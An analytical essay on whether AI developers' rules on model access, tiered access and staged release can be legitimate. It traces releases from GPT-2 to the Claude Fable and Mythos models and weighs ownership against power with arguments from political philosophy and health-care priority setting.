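# The legitimacy of AI developers' rules on model access and deployment

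## How AI developers control who can use a model, and when

The developer of an artificial intelligence (AI) model decides who may use it, in what form and from what date. A few companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, make these decisions for the most capable models. Such a model consists mainly of its weights, billions of numbers adjusted during training until the model can write prose, produce software or carry out long tasks on a computer. Anyone who has the weights and enough hardware can run the model, and everyone else has to use it through someone who runs it.

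Developers often combine tiered access with staged release. In tiered access, they give users different models or different levels of safeguards, depending on who the users are and what they want to do. Safeguards are measures that make a model refuse, redirect or report certain requests. In staged release, developers make a model available in steps, to more users or in fuller form, and leave time between steps to observe the effects.

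### The forms in which a developer can offer a model

| Form | Who can use the model | What the developer can see | What the developer can change or withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | The company's staff and systems | All use, if it keeps logs | Everything |
| Vetted group | Organisations or people it has approved | Use, on agreed terms | Safeguards, membership, the whole service |
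| Paid programming interface | Customers with an account | Requests and answers, unless a contract limits the records | Safeguards, usage limits, single accounts, the whole service |
| Public chat product | Almost anyone | Conversations, within its privacy terms | The same, and the product built around the model |
| Downloadable weights | Anyone with the hardware | Almost nothing | Future versions only |

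Internal deployment, a developer's own use of a model, usually comes before external release. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defined it as making a system available exclusively to the organisation that developed it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) dropped "exclusively", because a company may also use a model it sells to the public to write code or generate training data for the model's successor. The wider definition fits current practice better. OpenAI, for example, has used Codex, a coding product it sells, to debug the training of new Codex versions. Outsiders see little of this internal use. California's SB 53, a state law on advanced AI, requires developers to submit quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, and the European Union's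 code of practice for general-purpose models calls for a description of each model's past and expected uses. Charnock and colleagues pointed out that neither specifies what developers must disclose about internal deployment.

Whether a developer offers a model to a vetted group, through a paid application programming interface (API) or in a public chat product, the model's weights stay on servers that the developer or a cloud partner controls. Users send requests and get answers back, and with an API the customer's own software does the sending. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) compares this arrangement to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building. The host can set detailed rules for use. In its early terms for GPT-3, a language model launched in 2020, OpenAI treated some uses as generally safe, such as extracting keywords from a passage. It banned others, such as spam, and judged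 sensitive ones, such as writing social media posts, case by case. It could also watch for violations, block violators and change the categories later.

A developer can cut off every customer of a model it hosts, because customers have no copy of their own. In June 2026 Anthropic suspended two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for all customers after a US export-control directive barred foreign nationals from using them. *Gatekeeping the Frontier* (2026), Louise Marie Hurel's commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, recounts that the directive came three days after the models launched.

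Developers' monitoring of how their models are used has gaps. Some business customers have contracts under which the developer keeps no record of their requests. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it began requiring that all traffic on models of that strength be retained for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes an alternative the company has since announced, in which automated monitoring runs on records that stay in the customer's own systems. Developers also can't be sure who is using a model, since approved users can share passwords or screens.

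An open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download and run, leaves the developer with almost none of these powers. The developer cannot see requests or recall copies, and users can retrain the model until the safeguards are gone. Partial restrictions have a poor record. Microsoft researchers, worried that their chatbot DialoGPT often produced offensive text, published the model without the last piece of code it needed to produce text, but users who found a substitute online had the full model. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes another case, in which Stability AI planned to host its image generator Stable Diffusion for a while before publishing the weights, but the weights leaked after 12 days. An open-weight developer's remaining control comes mostly from what it did before release, such as training the model so that it never learns a dangerous skill.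 The largest models are also out of reach for some people because ordinary computers cannot run them.

### Whether, to whom, and with which safeguards

"Releasing" a model covers three separate decisions: whether anyone outside the company may use it, who may do so, and which safeguards apply to them. Anthropic's launch of 9 June 2026 is a useful example because every version used the same underlying model.

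Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Anthropic made Fable 5 available to everyone, but passed requests on certain topics in cybersecurity, biology or chemistry to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic offered Mythos 5, the same model without the cybersecurity safeguards, to a small group of security specialists and infrastructure providers in Project Glasswing, its programme for securing critical software. It also planned a version for selected biologists that would remove the biology and chemistry safeguards but keep the cybersecurity ones.

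Anthropic's release of the model was therefore of limited use to a biologist outside the selected group. Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions, but this is an average over all users, most of whom presumably never ask about proteins. Anthropic also said that most requests related to biology and chemistry would go to the weaker model for the time being, so a working biochemist would have run into the restriction constantly. Such a person might agree with the general release and still object to the breadth of the safeguards, or to the choice of who could have them removed.

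Kembery and Reed (2024), in *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedure for Model Access Decisions*, proposed a grid for separating such choices. Its rows are groups of users, from governments and safety institutes to the general public, and its columns are styles of access: a chat window, an API, an API that also allows further training, and the weights themselves. Each cell needs its own judgement of risk and benefit. Kembery and Reed found that companies at the time made these judgements in an ad hoc and opaque way. OpenAI's safety framework, its published document on dangerous capabilities and the safeguards they call for, mentioned restricting dangerous models to trusted parties but gave no criteria for trust. A year later, *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a paper on giving cyber defenders better AI than attackers, still listed guidelines for sorting users into tiers as future work.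 The lack of criteria matters more now that companies run trusted access programmes, in which a developer vets users and gives those it approves capabilities that it refuses to others.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer give different groups different access. Anyone can download the model and decide which safeguards to keep.

### One model from training to general release

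Suppose a company has just finished training a model called Heron. Early tests suggest that Heron is far better than its predecessor at finding software flaws.

The company first decides whether its own staff may use Heron, and with what permissions, because a model working on the company's code and servers can damage them. Anthropic faced this choice in February 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, the forerunner of Mythos 5. According to the model's system card, the technical report that accompanies a launch, Anthropic held a 24-hour internal review before opening an early version to widespread internal use. The review, the first of its kind at Anthropic, checked whether the model behaved as intended.

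Next the company chooses testers. Its own evaluators may work with a version that has no safeguards, to learn what Heron could do for someone who bypassed them. Outside testers, perhaps including government bodies, also get access before any customer does. Staff may already be relying on Heron every day. Anthropic began using Mythos Preview internally on 24 February and gave its first outside partners access in April. In a risk report that month, Anthropic wrote that staff used the model heavily for coding and data generation.

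After reviewing the test results, the company makes the central deployment decision, which is whether to offer Heron to anyone outside and with what safeguards. If it chooses a limited release, it has to pick the first users, perhaps security firms and the makers of widely used software. It also has to decide what they may use Heron for, what records the company keeps, and what they pay. In the meantime, any firm left out may face better-equipped competitors or attackers.

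While this group works, engineers build safeguards for everyone else, and the developer has to decide how sensitive to make them. A stricter filter stops more attackers but also blocks more students and system administrators. A more precise filter takes longer to build, which can delay the release. Anthropic chose to release Fable 5 sooner, with safeguards that it called overly broad.

At general release, developers also make choices about products and prices. Some limits on access at this stage are unrelated to safety. For example, Anthropic included Fable 5 in its subscriptions for two weeks and planned to charge extra for it after that until it had enough computing capacity. Users who lose access may not be able to tell whether the cause is limited capacity or a safety restriction, so the reason a company gives matters.

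The company continues to control access to Heron after the launch. It can admit more firms to the restricted version, narrow the filters, suspend an account or retire the model. It can also publish the weights, the only step in this process that it cannot reverse.

### From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos

OpenAI set the precedent in February 2019 with GPT-2, a language model that had 1.5 billion parameters and could write coherent paragraphs. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said it would publish only a much smaller version, because people might use the full one to generate deceptive, biased or abusive language at scale. Its examples included fake news, impersonation and phishing. It called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. It acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the model, but argued that withholding the full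 model's weights would limit how many did so at first and give the field time for discussion.

The term "staged release" came into use three months later, in May, when OpenAI moved from withholding the full model to releasing progressively larger versions, as MIT Technology Review reported at the time. OpenAI released a version with 345 million parameters to the public and shared the two largest with selected partners, then published the second largest in August and the full model in November. By then, a Cornell University survey had found that readers gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the next size down. The small difference made OpenAI more inclined to publish the full model. OpenAI also reported no strong evidence of misuse, but acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat. This finding is weak support for staging, because the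 delay may have prevented harm or there may have been little harm to prevent. Other groups had meanwhile published larger models, but OpenAI continued its staged release so that later developers would have a complete test case.

Shevlane's chapter, written when GPT-3 was the leading example of structured access, contrasts this approach with the "selective disclosure" of GPT-2's staged release, in which anyone who downloaded a version could keep it and alter it. Structured access lets people use a model without giving them a copy they can freely keep and alter. It needs controls on use, which govern who may do what, and controls on modification and reproduction, which stop users from altering or rebuilding the model to escape the controls on use. Shevlane compares this to laboratories that print DNA to order and screen each order for dangerous sequences.

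Solaiman, writing in early 2023, placed the options on a scale of six levels: fully closed, staged, hosted, API, downloadable and fully open. Solaiman found that large companies had mostly moved towards the closed end since GPT-2. The scale is still useful, though staged release doesn't fit it well because it is a timetable that can end at any of the other levels. In *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance*, Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024) worried more generally that such scales suggest usefulness and risk grow steadily with each step towards openness. Recommendations for the strongest systems have changed little since 2023. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) recommends hosted access or formal agreements, with identity checks, logs and the power to revoke access.

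In 2026 restricted release returned for the strongest models, and the stated danger was much more specific than it had been for GPT-2. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help, and in April it gave the model only to a few partners. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos*, was right that the reasons differed, since OpenAI in 2019 did not know what its model might do, whereas Anthropic had watched its model break into software. But he overstated the gap between the two releases when he called Mythos Preview the first model since GPT-2 that the public initially could not use at all. Solaiman's examples of fully closed systems include Google's Imagen and DeepMind's Gopher, both from the years between.

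The arrangement has since become routine. Anthropic launched Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 together in September, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), and released version 5.2 of each in November. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) again describes one underlying model offered in two forms, Fable for all users and Mythos for organisations that apply and pass the company's checks. OpenAI has its own access tiers for security researchers.

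Shevlane foresaw the objection that structured access concentrates power in developers, and gave two replies. First, publishing the weights lets each user do as they like but gives nobody a say over how others use the model, so it does not distribute the power to set rules. Second, structured access could operate within a wider system in which governments or independent bodies set the standards. The second reply depends on someone building that system. In June 2026, Hurel judged that companies still set access standards ad hoc, and asked who draws the tiers, by what published criteria, and what recourse excluded people have. Even a company's own published rules may not determine whether it restricts access. Anthropic noted that its safety framework had not required it to withhold Mythos Preview from general release.

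Within the limits of the law and occasional government orders, the company that builds a model writes the rules on who may use it, applies them to each applicant and changes them when it sees fit. People who had no part in making the rules have to live with them. The question is whether the rules can be legitimate, meaning that the company has the standing to make them and that those people have reason to respect them even when they disagree.

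## Is refusing access a business decision or an exercise of power?

Defenders of AI developers can argue that a company owns its model and so may refuse access to it, much as a shop may turn a customer away. On this view, access rules may be foolish or annoying, but their legitimacy is not in question. Critics answer that a company with an important product that few others can supply has power over the people it turns away, and that such power needs a justification that an ordinary sale does not.

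### The ownership argument

The argument runs as follows:

1. The model is the company's property.
2. An owner may choose its customers.
3. Anyone the company turns away can go elsewhere.
4. So the company owes them no special justification.

The claim about property is the easiest to defend. A developer pays for the chips, the engineers and the electricity. In the July 2026 essay *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, the computer scientist Andy Konwinski put the full cost of training a new frontier model in the billions. Konwinski also pointed out that universities produced many of the breakthroughs behind these models and that the open internet made much of their training data possible. Perhaps this gives the public some moral claim to share in the benefits, but it doesn't make the public a part-owner, just as a drug company still owns a drug that builds on published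 research.

Libertarians have long defended a business owner's right to choose customers. In 2005, after some American pharmacists refused to fill prescriptions for emergency contraception, the governor of Illinois ordered pharmacies to fill all prescriptions. *Pharmacists and Freedom* (2005), published by the libertarian foundation FEE, treated private property and individual freedom as the way to settle such disputes. A seller who must serve everyone is also under compulsion. An AI developer has a further reason to want to choose its customers, because it may end up helping one of them write malware.

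A refusal also seems to leave people no worse off. Nobody had Claude Mythos Preview before Anthropic trained it, so a firm that Anthropic left out in April 2026 still had all the tools it had the month before.

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, who has written about employers' power over workers, gives a reason for caution about the appeal to property. If one person owns a field, the state stops seven billion others from using it without permission. Anderson accepts this restriction because people have far more opportunities in a society with secure property than in one without it. But that justification depends on results, so ownership alone is not enough to defend control of an asset when that control closes off more opportunities than it opens.

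Much then depends on the claim that people can go elsewhere. The economists Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz used the same idea to deny that employers have any authority over their staff. They argued that an employer can stop buying someone's labour just as a shopper can stop buying from a grocer. Anderson replied that by this reasoning Mussolini was no dictator, since Italians were free to emigrate. The chance that people will leave gives a ruler some reason to behave, but it does not remove the ruler's authority. Leaving also tends to hurt the weaker side more. A large developer is barely affected by losing one customer, while a start-up that loses its model may have nothing to sell.

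### The power argument

Konwinski compares AI to railways, oil, electricity and the internet, which changed who could take part in the economy. If the comparison is right, access to AI matters much more than access to most products. There are also few suppliers. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes frontier training as out of reach for almost any company, and suggests that international rules could concentrate on the five to ten largest. The paper counts this as an advantage because regulators would have few firms to watch, but it is a disadvantage for anyone looking for a second supplier.

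The argument then depends on a link between refusing people and governing them. In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, the philosopher Seth Lazar (2022) defined power as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes when they cannot do the same to you. For Lazar, to govern is to settle, implement and enforce the norms that determine how an institution functions. A chatbot's refusal takes an option away from the user. In *Automatic Authorities*, Lazar (2024) noted that companies describe such measures as aligning models with human values. He thought this was partly true, but that the companies were also using the model to govern its users. Tiered access goes further, because the same request can succeed for one person and fail for another.

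On this view, a developer that sets the tiers acts much like a public authority. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), a paper on global AI governance, argues more generally that private firms now make many of the most consequential decisions about frontier AI, including when to release it. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) describes private rule-making of this kind as public authority in practice, without the usual ways a public authorises those who rule it.

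Konwinski was responding to covert limits that Anthropic placed on some of Claude Fable 5's answers and then withdrew. The policy's content troubled him less than the fact that the company's leaders "assumed the decision was theirs to make". His objection still needs an argument, because most decisions about a product do belong to the company that makes it.

An example from Lazar makes the objection more persuasive. During the COVID-19 pandemic, governments wanted phone apps that would trace an infected person's contacts. On most phones, the apps could work properly only through a Bluetooth protocol developed by Apple and Google. The two companies chose a decentralised design that protected privacy but could not supply data for manual contact tracing. They may have balanced privacy and public health correctly, but Lazar argues that the health authorities of democratic states should have made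 that decision.

Abiri's *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) similarly separates the quality of a rule from the right to make it. Discussing Anthropic's document on how Claude should behave, Abiri argued that serious intellectual work does not give a company democratic authority. That is true, but the power argument doesn't need so demanding a standard, because a company can owe people reasons and a fair hearing without needing a democratic mandate.

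A harder problem for the critics is that private companies often govern because nobody else is doing it, as Lazar acknowledged. No law specified which organisations should get Mythos Preview first. Anthropic could not have avoided deciding for others, because publishing the weights would have exposed people to attacks without asking them, and keeping the model in-house would have denied everyone else a tool for repairing software. Having power over others is therefore not in itself evidence of wrongdoing, but a company that has it cannot fully justify its decisions by saying that it owns the model.

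Lazar doubts that customers' agreement to a company's terms does much to make those terms legitimate. People's agreement carries moral weight only if they had a reasonable alternative, and they cannot agree on behalf of others who are harmed. For example, a software company that agrees to a developer's terms does not do so on behalf of the people whose records it stores.

Warnings about concentrated access predate the present programmes. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group fast.ai, opposed proposals to license the developers of advanced models. He argued that nobody can guarantee the safety of a general-purpose model, so regulators would end up confining the public to a narrow service while insiders kept the full version. If AI became powerful enough, he warned, those insiders could become more powerful than any state. Howard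 was worried about the effects of a licensing law, but developers adopted many of the restrictions without one.

### How much control counts as power over someone?

Anderson uses the term "private government" for an arrangement in which some people can give you orders, punish you for disobeying, and treat the way they do so as none of your business. Her main example is the American workplace, where employers can dismiss most staff for almost any reason. The description partly fits an AI developer's customers, including those in a trusted access programme, because they work under rules they did not help write, and the developer watches for violations and can suspend them. It fits rejected applicants badly, because the developer gives them no orders to obey.

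Philip Pettit's theory of domination covers exclusion more directly. In *Liberdade como antipoder* (2010), the Portuguese translation of a 1996 essay, Pettit says that one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere, with impunity and at will, in certain choices the other is in a position to make. To interfere is to make someone's choices worse, more or less on purpose. What counts as worse depends on the context, so an omission can be interference. A pharmacist who refuses, for no good reason, to sell an urgently needed medicine interferes with the patient. On Pettit's view, the only doctor in an area also has power over people who may need help one day, even if the doctor never turns anyone away.

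The point that a refusal leaves people where they were is weaker when they could normally expect access. Customers of a pharmacy can normally expect to buy what it stocks, so a patient who is refused a medicine has grounds for complaint even though he didn't have it yesterday. It's much less clear what anyone can expect with a model that is a few weeks old. A firm has little ground for complaint if the developer has offered the model to almost no one, but more once the developer is supplying the firm's competitors.

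AI developers face some checks. They lose revenue when they refuse customers, they attract criticism, and a government can overrule them, as the US export-control directive of June 2026 showed. But *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) found no forum before which the companies must justify their safety decisions. It credited them with investing more in safety than any law required, yet rated their voluntary commitments as failing on non-domination, because the people affected cannot contest deployment decisions. The rating is too sweeping if it covers every refusal, since someone who can get the same help from another chatbot in a minute is hardly under Anthropic's power.

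The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) discusses the problem of "cheap domination", the risk of seeing domination everywhere. For example, the students in a lecture hall could stop the professor from teaching if they all chose to. If that possibility alone amounts to domination, everyone is dominated all the time and nobody has grounds for complaint.

Lazar avoids this by measuring power by its degree (how large and lasting its effects are), its scope (how much of a person's life it reaches), and its concentration (how many people are subject to it). Lazar allows very permissive standards of justification when the stakes are low. The standards can also be permissive when a choice is personal. Someone who does not return another person's love has great power over that person but owes no justification, because whom to love is each person's own affair. The ownership argument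 in effect treats the choice of customers as personal too. That seems right for a piano teacher with ten pupils, but much less so for a company whose rules apply to millions of people.

### Four refusals compared

These theories rely mainly on four factors: how important the good is, what alternatives people have, how much they depend on the supplier, and how much discretion the supplier has to refuse. The table applies these factors to four cases.

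| Refusal | Importance | Alternatives | Dependence | Discretion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A restaurant turns away a diner | Low | Many, close by | Almost none | Wide, within discrimination law |
| A railway refuses freight | High for a farm or a mine | Often none on the route | Heavy | Narrow, because of the common-carrier duty |
| A social network bans a user | Anything from a pastime to a livelihood | Other networks, without the same people | Grows with use | Wide |
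| An AI developer refuses a hospital's security team | High | Weaker models, perhaps a rival's | Mostly indirect | Wide |

The ownership argument works well for the restaurant as long as the refusal is isolated. Under racial segregation in the American South, restaurant after restaurant refused Black travellers, so having many restaurants did not help them. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 took away the owners' right to refuse service because of race. AI developers could unintentionally create a much milder version of this problem. If they all adopt similar criteria, a researcher with no institutional affiliation who is refused by one will be refused by the others too.

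A railway company cannot freely choose its customers, even if it owns all its track. As a common carrier, a business that offers to carry goods for the public, it has a legal duty to accept goods from anyone who will pay a reasonable price, unless it has a good reason to refuse, such as a lack of room. This duty limits the company's discretion without taking away its property. A farmer with only one railway nearby still depends on it just as much, but the railway cannot use that dependence to settle a grudge or favour a friend.

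The comparison has limits when applied to AI. A carrier takes on the duty by offering its service to the general public. Anthropic offers Fable to the public but has offered Mythos only to selected organisations, so the duty would not cover Mythos under the traditional test. A company could therefore avoid the duty by never making its most important product generally available. A developer also has a reason for caution that a railway carrying grain does not, since the danger lies in what the customer will do with the service. A strict duty to serve everyone would make tiered access impossible. The more useful part of the common-carrier rule is that a company must have a good reason to refuse service.

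Lazar's *Governing the Algorithmic City* (2024) points out that exclusion from a social network can lock a person out of a vital market or disrupt a relationship, because these networks control access to other people. A rival network may have equally good software, but switching to it doesn't help if the user's customers and friends are not there. An AI model's usefulness mostly doesn't depend on who else uses it. If two models are equally good at finding software flaws, a security team can use either. On this point, the ownership argument is stronger for AI developers than for social networks.

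Suppose a hospital's security team asks for a model without cybersecurity safeguards so that it can test the hospital's systems, and the developer refuses. The public version may route the team's requests to a weaker model. Even if the hospital had never been a customer, the developer's decisions about others would affect it. If attackers get similar tools, the hospital's defences will matter more than before. But other companies write most of the software the hospital uses, and if they have access, they can fix flaws in it. That reduces the harm from the refusal, though it doesn't help with systems the hospital built or configured itself.

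Pointing to ownership is not an adequate reply to this team, because the team is asking for something important from one of very few suppliers, and the supplier can refuse for almost any reason. The refusal may still be correct, for example if the developer cannot confirm who the applicants are or thinks their network is too insecure for the model. The power argument establishes that the team is entitled to a reason of this kind.

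### When a delay of months still matters

A defender of the companies can accept all this and reply that the power doesn't last. Rivals release comparable models, and open-weight models catch up with the best closed ones within months. So the hospital has to wait, but after that no single company can deny it the capability.

This is the strongest reply available, but it has changed since 2023. Howard thought at the time that an organisation could train a competitive model for about $100 million, which every company on a list of the world's 2,000 largest could afford. Konwinski's estimate is in the billions, so most of them can no longer realistically build their own. Organisations with the hardware and staff to run a model can still download someone else's.

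Open-weight models answer the power argument better than rival services do. A customer who moves from Anthropic to OpenAI gets a supplier with much the same power to change the rules or close the account. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts a similar objection to wage work from nineteenth-century labour reformers, who argued that a worker without land or tools could not produce anything without taking on a master. Competition between employers may improve the terms, but the worker still depends on one of them. Nobody can take back a downloaded model, so its user is free of the supplier for as long as that model is good enough.

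An alternative can come too late to be equal, depending on what happens during the wait. Scientific American's *Druggists Shouldn’t Be Morality Police* describes a young mother in Ohio who asked for emergency contraception at her local Walmart in January 2007. The pharmacist told her that no one there would sell it to her, although the shop had it in stock, and she had to drive 45 miles to another pharmacy. Delaying emergency contraception can raise the odds of pregnancy. Delay can also matter in security work, since a hospital that gets a flaw-finding model in July cannot use it to prevent a break-in in May.

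A delay of a few months also matters when competitors already have access. A security firm that loses its clients to a better-equipped rival won't necessarily win them back when it gets the same model. Because the delay recurs with each release, an organisation that always has to wait for the open-weight version stays a few months behind. Howard expected the gap to widen, since those with full access to one model can build the next one faster. A translator or a student, by contrast, can usually wait a few months for a better model and lose very little.

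Developers cannot put too much weight on the wait being short, because their case for giving defenders early access is that a few months' head start lets them repair software before attackers catch up. If those months are so valuable to the chosen defenders, a hospital that was not chosen also loses something by waiting. A developer could still argue that it chose the applicants who would protect the most people, but it would then be defending its selection criteria and conceding that the choice needs a defense.

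Most individual refusals will remain minor, and the ownership argument is enough to justify them, but it is not enough to justify the criteria behind them. Lazar observes that a platform's decision to promote or demote one person's post may have low stakes, while its policy on promotion can shape a country's public debate. Similarly, a developer may owe a curious student little explanation for a refusal but still have to justify its rules to the public, because those rules also determine which hospitals, banks and power companies can search their own systems for flaws first.

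## What would make a developer's access rules legitimate

A company that controls an important model owes people a justification for its access criteria. Debates about international organisations, health insurers and social networks have produced standards for judging unelected rule-makers, which we can use to assess that justification. The standards need some adjustment because none of these bodies is quite like an AI developer.

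### Legitimate, lawful, right or merely accepted

In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006), the philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane define legitimacy as the right to rule. In their account, ruling includes making rules and trying to get people to follow them by penalizing disobedience or rewarding compliance. A developer does this when it suspends an account or opens a restricted model to an approved firm.

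People have a reason to comply with a legitimate rule-maker whether or not they like a particular rule. Buchanan and Keohane give the example of a club, whose members have a reason to follow even its useless rules because they agreed to follow them all. Suppose a developer denies access to a security researcher who is sure the decision is a mistake. If the developer's rules are legitimate, she has a reason to contest the decision openly rather than borrow an approved colleague's password. If they are not, she may still decide against borrowing it, perhaps because shared passwords help attackers, but the developer's decision does not by itself give her a reason.

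A decision can be legitimate without being lawful, correct or popular, and the reverse is also true. The developer of Heron, the invented flaw-finding model, could make decisions about its restricted version that have just one of these qualities:

| The decision is only | What happens |
|---|---|
| Lawful | The developer turns down a capable security firm because the firm's founder once mocked its chief executive. No law forbids this, but everyone who hears the reason is appalled. |
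| Right | An employee secretly approves a friend's firm, in breach of an export rule and company policy. The firm happens to be the one best placed to repair a flaw in hospital software. People are outraged when they find out how it got in. |
| Accepted | The developer announces that independent experts choose the participants, and applicants trust the scheme. In fact the sales department picks big spenders, who do little with the model. The false announcement breaks consumer law. |
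| Legitimate | The developer follows published criteria, hears the applicant and offers an outside appeal, but wrongly turns down a firm that would have done a lot of good. It also misses a filing deadline in an obscure statute, and a false rumour convinces the public that the process was rigged. |

The last row is the most debatable. A company that knowingly broke the law would damage its claim to make rules for others, but an overlooked deadline seems too minor to do that.

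A court's decision can be legitimate but wrong. Nyrup (2021) points out in *From General Principles to Procedural Values* that people can accept a "not guilty" verdict from a fair trial even if they believe the defendant did it. Conversely, a dictator who sends food to a famine area does the right thing without having any right to govern. Legitimacy and correctness are still connected, because people have reason to doubt a procedure that keeps producing terrible results.

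An opinion poll can only measure a developer's perceived legitimacy. That perception matters in practice because people who think a rule is rigged are more likely to evade it. But a good poll result wouldn't show that the developer's rules are legitimate, since the applicants in the third row of the table would have given it excellent scores.

Legitimacy is also less demanding than justice. People disagree about what a just distribution of access would look like, and if they supported only institutions that matched their own idea of justice, they could rarely support the same one. Buchanan and Keohane add that progress towards justice needs working institutions. A critic can therefore think a trusted access programme is unfair to small firms and still try to reform it rather than undermine it.

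### Does the rule-maker have to be a democracy?

A common objection is that no company can meet any such standard, because only a democratic state has the right to make rules for the public. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* takes a similar view and reserves its lowest legitimacy grade for private bodies that exercise government-like authority without democratic authorisation or accountability to the people affected. There is a good reason for the objection, since elections, unlike company boards, at least count citizens equally when they disagree about values.

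Buchanan and Keohane faced the same objection about bodies such as the World Trade Organization (WTO) and the International Monetary Fund (IMF). They considered three simple standards and rejected each of them as insufficient or unworkable:

- *Consent of states.* Many governments abuse their own citizens and so have no legitimacy to pass on.
- *Consent of democratic states.* This is more plausible, but a weak state can hardly afford to stay out of the WTO, officials make many decisions far from any voter, and democracies tend to neglect foreigners.
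- *Global democracy.* The institutions it would need do not exist, and there is no worldwide public used to deciding things together.

They proposed the Complex Standard, which keeps the continuing consent of democratic states as a strong presumption and adds three criteria. An institution must not persist in violating the most basic human rights. It must provide benefits that people could not otherwise get, and its claim to legitimacy weakens if a feasible alternative would do significantly better. It must also have integrity, meaning no glaring gap between its conduct and its stated goals or procedures. The IMF showed such a gap in the 1990s, when it was consistently easier on borrowers with rich and powerful patrons.

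Outsiders often struggle to tell whether an institution meets these criteria, but they can more easily tell whether it hides the information they would need. Buchanan and Keohane compare this to buying a used car. If the seller won't let a mechanic look at the car, the buyer can assume that something is wrong. Buchanan and Keohane therefore also require institutions to justify their more controversial policies in public and to release enough information for outside groups to dispute those policies, including their goals.

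This answers part of the democratic objection. Handing the decision to a democratic state would still leave many affected people without a vote. A law passed in Washington, for example, would not give a hospital in Nairobi any say in an American company's access rules. Even within a state, elections alone do not make government agencies legitimate. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* ties their legitimacy to administrative law, which requires agencies to act lawfully, give reasons, let people participate and submit to review.

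But AI developers have a weaker mandate than the WTO, and less excuse for that weakness. States created the WTO by treaty, whereas no group of states set up OpenAI or Anthropic to ration access to AI models. Buchanan and Keohane also do not require global institutions to be democratic, partly because democracy is unavailable at that level, but a national parliament can pass a law about a company in its own territory.

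A developer also claims less authority than a state does. It can withhold its own model, but it cannot imprison anyone or forbid people to use a rival's. Bernstein (2011), in *Legitimacy in intergovernmental and non-state global governance*, warned that starting from democratic legitimacy prejudges the appropriate standard, which depends partly on the communities that have to accept an institution's authority. At most, a developer can plausibly claim a limited and provisional right to set access rules where legislators have not done so. It has no right to override legislation.

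### What health insurers owe the patients they turn down

Private health insurers are a closer comparison than the WTO. They decide whether to pay for a treatment, which can matter enormously to the patient, and reasonable people disagree about the principles that should guide these decisions. The philosopher Norman Daniels and the physician James Sabin addressed this problem in *Limits to Health Care* (1997), and their approach became known as "accountability for reasonableness".

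Daniels already had a well-known theory of justice in health. According to *Should We Use Citizens' Assemblies to Make Health Policy?*, disputes over real treatments convinced him that any such theory was too general to settle them. Most people agree, for instance, that very sick patients deserve some priority even if the same money would produce more health elsewhere. They don't agree on how much. Daniels and Sabin therefore looked for procedures that the losing side could accept. Nyrup sets out their four conditions:

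- *Publicity.* The public can find out the reasons for a decision.
- *Relevance.* The decision rests on reasons that fair-minded people would accept as relevant.
- *Revision and appeals.* People can challenge a decision, and the decision-maker can change it in the light of new evidence or arguments.
- *Enforcement.* Voluntary or public regulation makes sure that the decision-maker meets the other three conditions.

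The relevance condition depends on who counts as fair-minded. *Priority setting in developing countries health care institutions*, which applied the framework in a Ugandan hospital, describes fair-minded people as those who seek to cooperate on terms they can justify to each other. Such a person may be disappointed when an insurer refuses a drug because trials found it did not work, but will accept that trial results are a relevant reason. They would not accept as relevant that the patient's employer was a small client. The condition does not require people to agree on how much weight each reason should get.

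Decision-makers can fall short of this standard even when their reasons are sensible. *Public involvement in the priority setting activities of a wait time management initiative* studied a programme in Ontario for shortening waits for treatment. Most of its expert panels used similar reasons, including scientific evidence, but did not try to state them explicitly or apply them consistently across decisions. Members of the public took no part, so nobody could tell whether they would have chosen the same reasons.

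Daniels and Sabin also thought that open and consistent procedures would make refusals more acceptable to the people refused. This is a prediction about perceived legitimacy, and *Does accountability for reasonableness work?* laid out a plan to evaluate the framework in the English bodies that buy health care for local populations. Their main claim doesn't depend on whether the prediction holds, because patients may stay angry at a decision that they have good reason to accept.

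The comparison with AI is weak in two ways. An insurer's members are entitled to something because they have paid for cover, while most applicants for a restricted model have no earlier claim on the developer. An insurer also usually refuses because money is limited, whereas a developer may refuse because it thinks the applicant is dangerous, and it may have good grounds for keeping some of its evidence secret. The developer still needs relevant reasons for refusing, but these grounds for secrecy limit how much it must publish about an individual case.

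### The trouble with "I agree"

In *Digital constitutionalism*, the legal scholar Nicolas Suzor (2016) applied a standard for governments to social networks run by private companies. That standard was the rule of law, the idea that those in power must themselves follow rules. He grouped its values under five headings: meaningful consent, transparency, equal and predictable treatment, due process (fair procedures, including a chance to appeal) and basic human rights. He did not think that every network must meet the standards of a state, and he accepted that networks have a legitimate interest in choosing their members. But he argued that a network should follow its own rules when it denies someone access.

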